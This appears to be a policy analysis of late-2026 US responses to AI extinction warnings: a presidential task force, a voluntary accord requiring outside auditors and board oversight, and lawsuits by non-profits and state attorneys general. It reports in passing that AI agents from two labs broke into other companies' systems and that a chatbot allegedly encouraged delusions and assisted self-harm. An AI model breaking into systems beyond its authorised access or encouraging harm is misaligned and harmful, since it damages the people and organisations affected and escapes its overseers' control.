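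On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to advise him, so its advice should arrive in February 2027. The task force's co-chair, Scott Kupor, said in an interview for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) that rigid legislation would quickly become obsolete. He also said that several federal agencies might regulate AI in their own areas, and planned to consult the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries first. If the task force recommends leaving regulation to these agencies, the loudest warning about extinction so far could lead to more sector-specific regulation.

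Trump's tone softened somewhat in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

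On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on dates. Each company is supposed to set up an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, but faces no penalty for missing the deadline (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Control standards and board reviews are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Auditors could therefore start work before anyone has agreed on what they should check.

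Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and reports to company boards can rival government oversight because of securities law. Presumably they mean that directors who receive a bad audit and tell investors there are no problems could face lawsuits for misleading them, which would give directors a strong reason to read the audits. But securities law protects investors, not other victims, such as a hospital whose records an AI agent steals. The threat of lawsuits is also weaker for a company that doesn't sell shares to the public, and OpenAI postponed its share sale in September.

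### Why the president's position moved

Trump doesn't seem to have credited the warnings with changing his mind, as Sunak did in Britain in 2023. Several other pressures pushed him in the same direction:

- The hacking incidents. Reuters, in the story carried by The Straits Times, links the scrutiny of the administration to the reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' systems.
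- The election. Opposition to data centres threatened Republican candidates, and polls showed that most Americans thought AI companies were doing too little to prevent serious harm.
- The companies. A voluntary agreement suited firms that might otherwise have faced the Senate's draft, and some of their leaders were important donors. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.
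- His own staff. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael resisted anything that might slow development.

The administration had also begun to act on advanced AI before September. Trump signed an order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a meeting in early August at which the White House and four companies reviewed the voluntary framework for early access to new models drawn up under that order. By October the Commerce Department had carried out voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

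Obernolte thought Trump's "hoax" remark was aimed at excessive regulation rather than all oversight. On that reading, Trump's policy changed much less than his tone, since he favoured voluntary measures in both August and December. The accord added outside auditors, a role for company boards and a public promise by company leaders, but no legal duty.

The timing suggests that Trump wanted more than to protect Republicans in the midterms, because his task force set deadlines a month after the 3 November vote, when he could have let the accord fade. By then he faced a Democratic Congress, and evidence that the companies were policing themselves would help him argue against a stricter law. Coxon and Hubinger most plausibly made the incidents harder to ignore. Trump probably would have had to respond to the break-ins anyway, but perhaps not three weeks later with the industry's leaders in front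 of the cameras.

### Two kinds of lawsuit

On 12 November four non-profits sued in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new AI models. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Alliance for Secure AI, and Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online.

In their complaint, the advocacy groups cite as evidence the companies' own acknowledgements that AI might someday destroy humanity. They say that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In court, a lawyer can ask why Amodei's company carried on despite his estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go really badly.

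No statute forbids building a superintelligence, so the plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a court stop unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list five such practices, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. They argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems. The second claim has a firmer basis because the break-ins have already happened. Public Citizen led with more immediate dangers in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The full headline mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction.

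The non-profits, which work on children's safety and consumer protection, say they had to take resources from other planned work to deal with threats from advancing models. Taken at face value, this is the kind of distraction that critics describe. But the plaintiffs blame the models, not the warnings, and they need to show a loss because private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property.

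The suit could also make executives less candid. If their public estimates of the risk can be used as evidence, company lawyers will advise them to stop giving estimates, and legislators would then know less about what insiders believe. A victory for the plaintiffs would matter far more, because it would halt frontier development at five companies without a vote in Congress, which is also a reason to expect a judge to be cautious. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the case and no defendant had filed a response.

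Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October over harms that people say they have already suffered. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted suicide or violence or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

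The attorneys general have the easier task, because a judge can examine conversations and injuries that have already occurred and can order changes to one product. Their suit followed one that Florida had filed in June, so the September warnings had little to do with it. But the warnings didn't stop it from going ahead five weeks after Coxon's post. OpenAI now has to defend itself in one court against the industry's statements that AI is dangerous, and elsewhere against its own statements that ChatGPT is safe.

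### Which outcomes bind anyone

| | Frontier-model controls, pause or ban | Particular uses and present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | No federal law; California's rules for AI auditors | No federal law |
| Voluntary commitments | Safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight under the accord | None in the accord |
| Proposals | Senate draft, off switch, standards for AI agents, ban on superintelligence | Easier lawsuits for people harmed by AI |
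| Lawsuits | Four non-profits against five companies | Eight attorneys general against OpenAI |

California's law is the only binding entry in the table, but the September warnings almost certainly didn't prompt it. The Korea Daily reported by 10 September that the state had enacted criteria and rules for independent auditors of AI products, with OpenAI's support. In election years California's legislators must pass nearly all bills by the end of August, so they almost certainly voted before Coxon resigned. The law only partly fits the first column, because it covers auditors of AI products in general. It could still make the federal accord more useful if its criteria apply to the auditors that the six companies hire. The Senate's draft would have overridden state laws, possibly including this one.

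The second column has far fewer entries than the first, as critics of the warnings would expect. But Congress wasn't passing rules on hiring or medical AI in August either, and the House barely met that autumn. The states write most of these rules, and most of their legislatures had finished for the year by September. They start meeting again in January 2027, and the bills they take up will show whether extinction has drawn attention away from hiring software and chatbots.
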